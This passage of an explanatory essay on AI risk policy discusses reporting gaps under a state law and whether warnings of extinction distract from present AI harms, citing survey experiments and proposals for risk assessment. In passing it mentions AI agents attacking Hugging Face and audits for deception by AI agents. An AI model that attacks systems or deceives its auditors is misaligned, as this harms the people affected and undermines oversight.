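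But a bank examiner in the same department might learn little from this. Developers write the summaries themselves, and only authorised staff can see them under the amended law. Developers also need to report only what meets the law's definitions. If a model consistently understated the risk of mortgages, its developer would have no duty under this law to tell the office, even if every bank in the state used the model.

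Kasirzadeh's proposal would require filling that gap with reports of ordinary faults as well as dangerous ones. It would also require someone to decide when accumulated damage had become alarming, and nobody knows where that threshold is. International control is even further away, because no international body has powers over AI comparable to those of nuclear inspectors.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harm

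One reason people dispute how much to talk about extinction is that a government office for catastrophic risk leaves fewer staff and less money for other work. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords took a milder view. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, but that catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out.

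*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) surveys reactions to a May 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Mark Riedl replied that attention and research funding are limited. Joanna Bryson accused the signatories of trying to interfere with regulation, and suggested that they wanted to slow or misdirect the EU's AI Act. Riedl's objection could be right even if every signatory was sincere. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists the charge of distraction as one of the three most popular arguments against discussing existential risk from AI.

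The best direct evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, or how much impact they would have.

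In the first and third experiments, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose slightly, though the rise in the third experiment was not significant once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests they ran. Participants in every group of the third experiment thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

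One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this fell just short of statistical significance after the same correction. The third experiment found a small rise, which could easily have been chance. It deserves more weight because it was larger and its participants rated every outcome, whereas those in the second rated only one of each type.

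Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about existential risk don't make people forget present harms. They don't show much about the effect of years of such coverage, and participants answered long before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The experiments also didn't measure budgets, legislation or the work of regulators. This is a serious gap, because the charge of distraction is largely about scarce resources. A participant can rate two dangers as equally serious, but a ministry with ten inspectors can't send all ten to both an AI laboratory and a bank on the same day. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself claimed only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

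The legislative record is mixed on whether warnings about extinction distract lawmakers from present harms. The EU postponed its rules on credit scoring by 16 months while its rules on the most capable models stayed in force, which a critic could take as a sign of distraction. But the same amendment also addressed harms that are already happening. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Neither decision shows what legislators would have done if nobody had warned them about extinction.

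Sætra and Danaher think the two sides often talk past each other because they confuse assessing a particular risk with the politics of risk. Assessing a risk means working out how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and what could reduce it. The politics concerns who chooses which risks to discuss, and who gains from the choice. Someone could accept a 1% estimate of the risk of extinction and still object that technology companies had used it to gain influence over the law. Proving this objection would not show that the estimate was wrong.

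Sætra and Danaher recommend assessing AI risks with the methods companies already use. A chemical manufacturer, for example, plans for a spill next week and also for the possibility that its whole business will become unacceptable in 30 years. Sætra and Danaher tentatively rate extinction from runaway AI as low likelihood and very high impact, and bias as very high likelihood and lower impact. A government could then decide to tolerate a risk for now, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it.

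Such a chart helps people state their disagreements, but it can't show how likely something is if it has never happened. Plotting each risk separately can also hide a shared cause, such as a fault in one model that both a bank and a weapons laboratory use. Sætra and Danaher accept that some critics would probably refuse to use the chart, because those critics suspect that people who talk about existential risk have darker motives.

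Even these critics might support some of the same rules as people who fear extinction. Sætra and Danaher mention audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI. An audit for racial bias in lending would use different tests from an audit for deception by an AI agent, but both require someone outside the company to have a legal right to examine the model.
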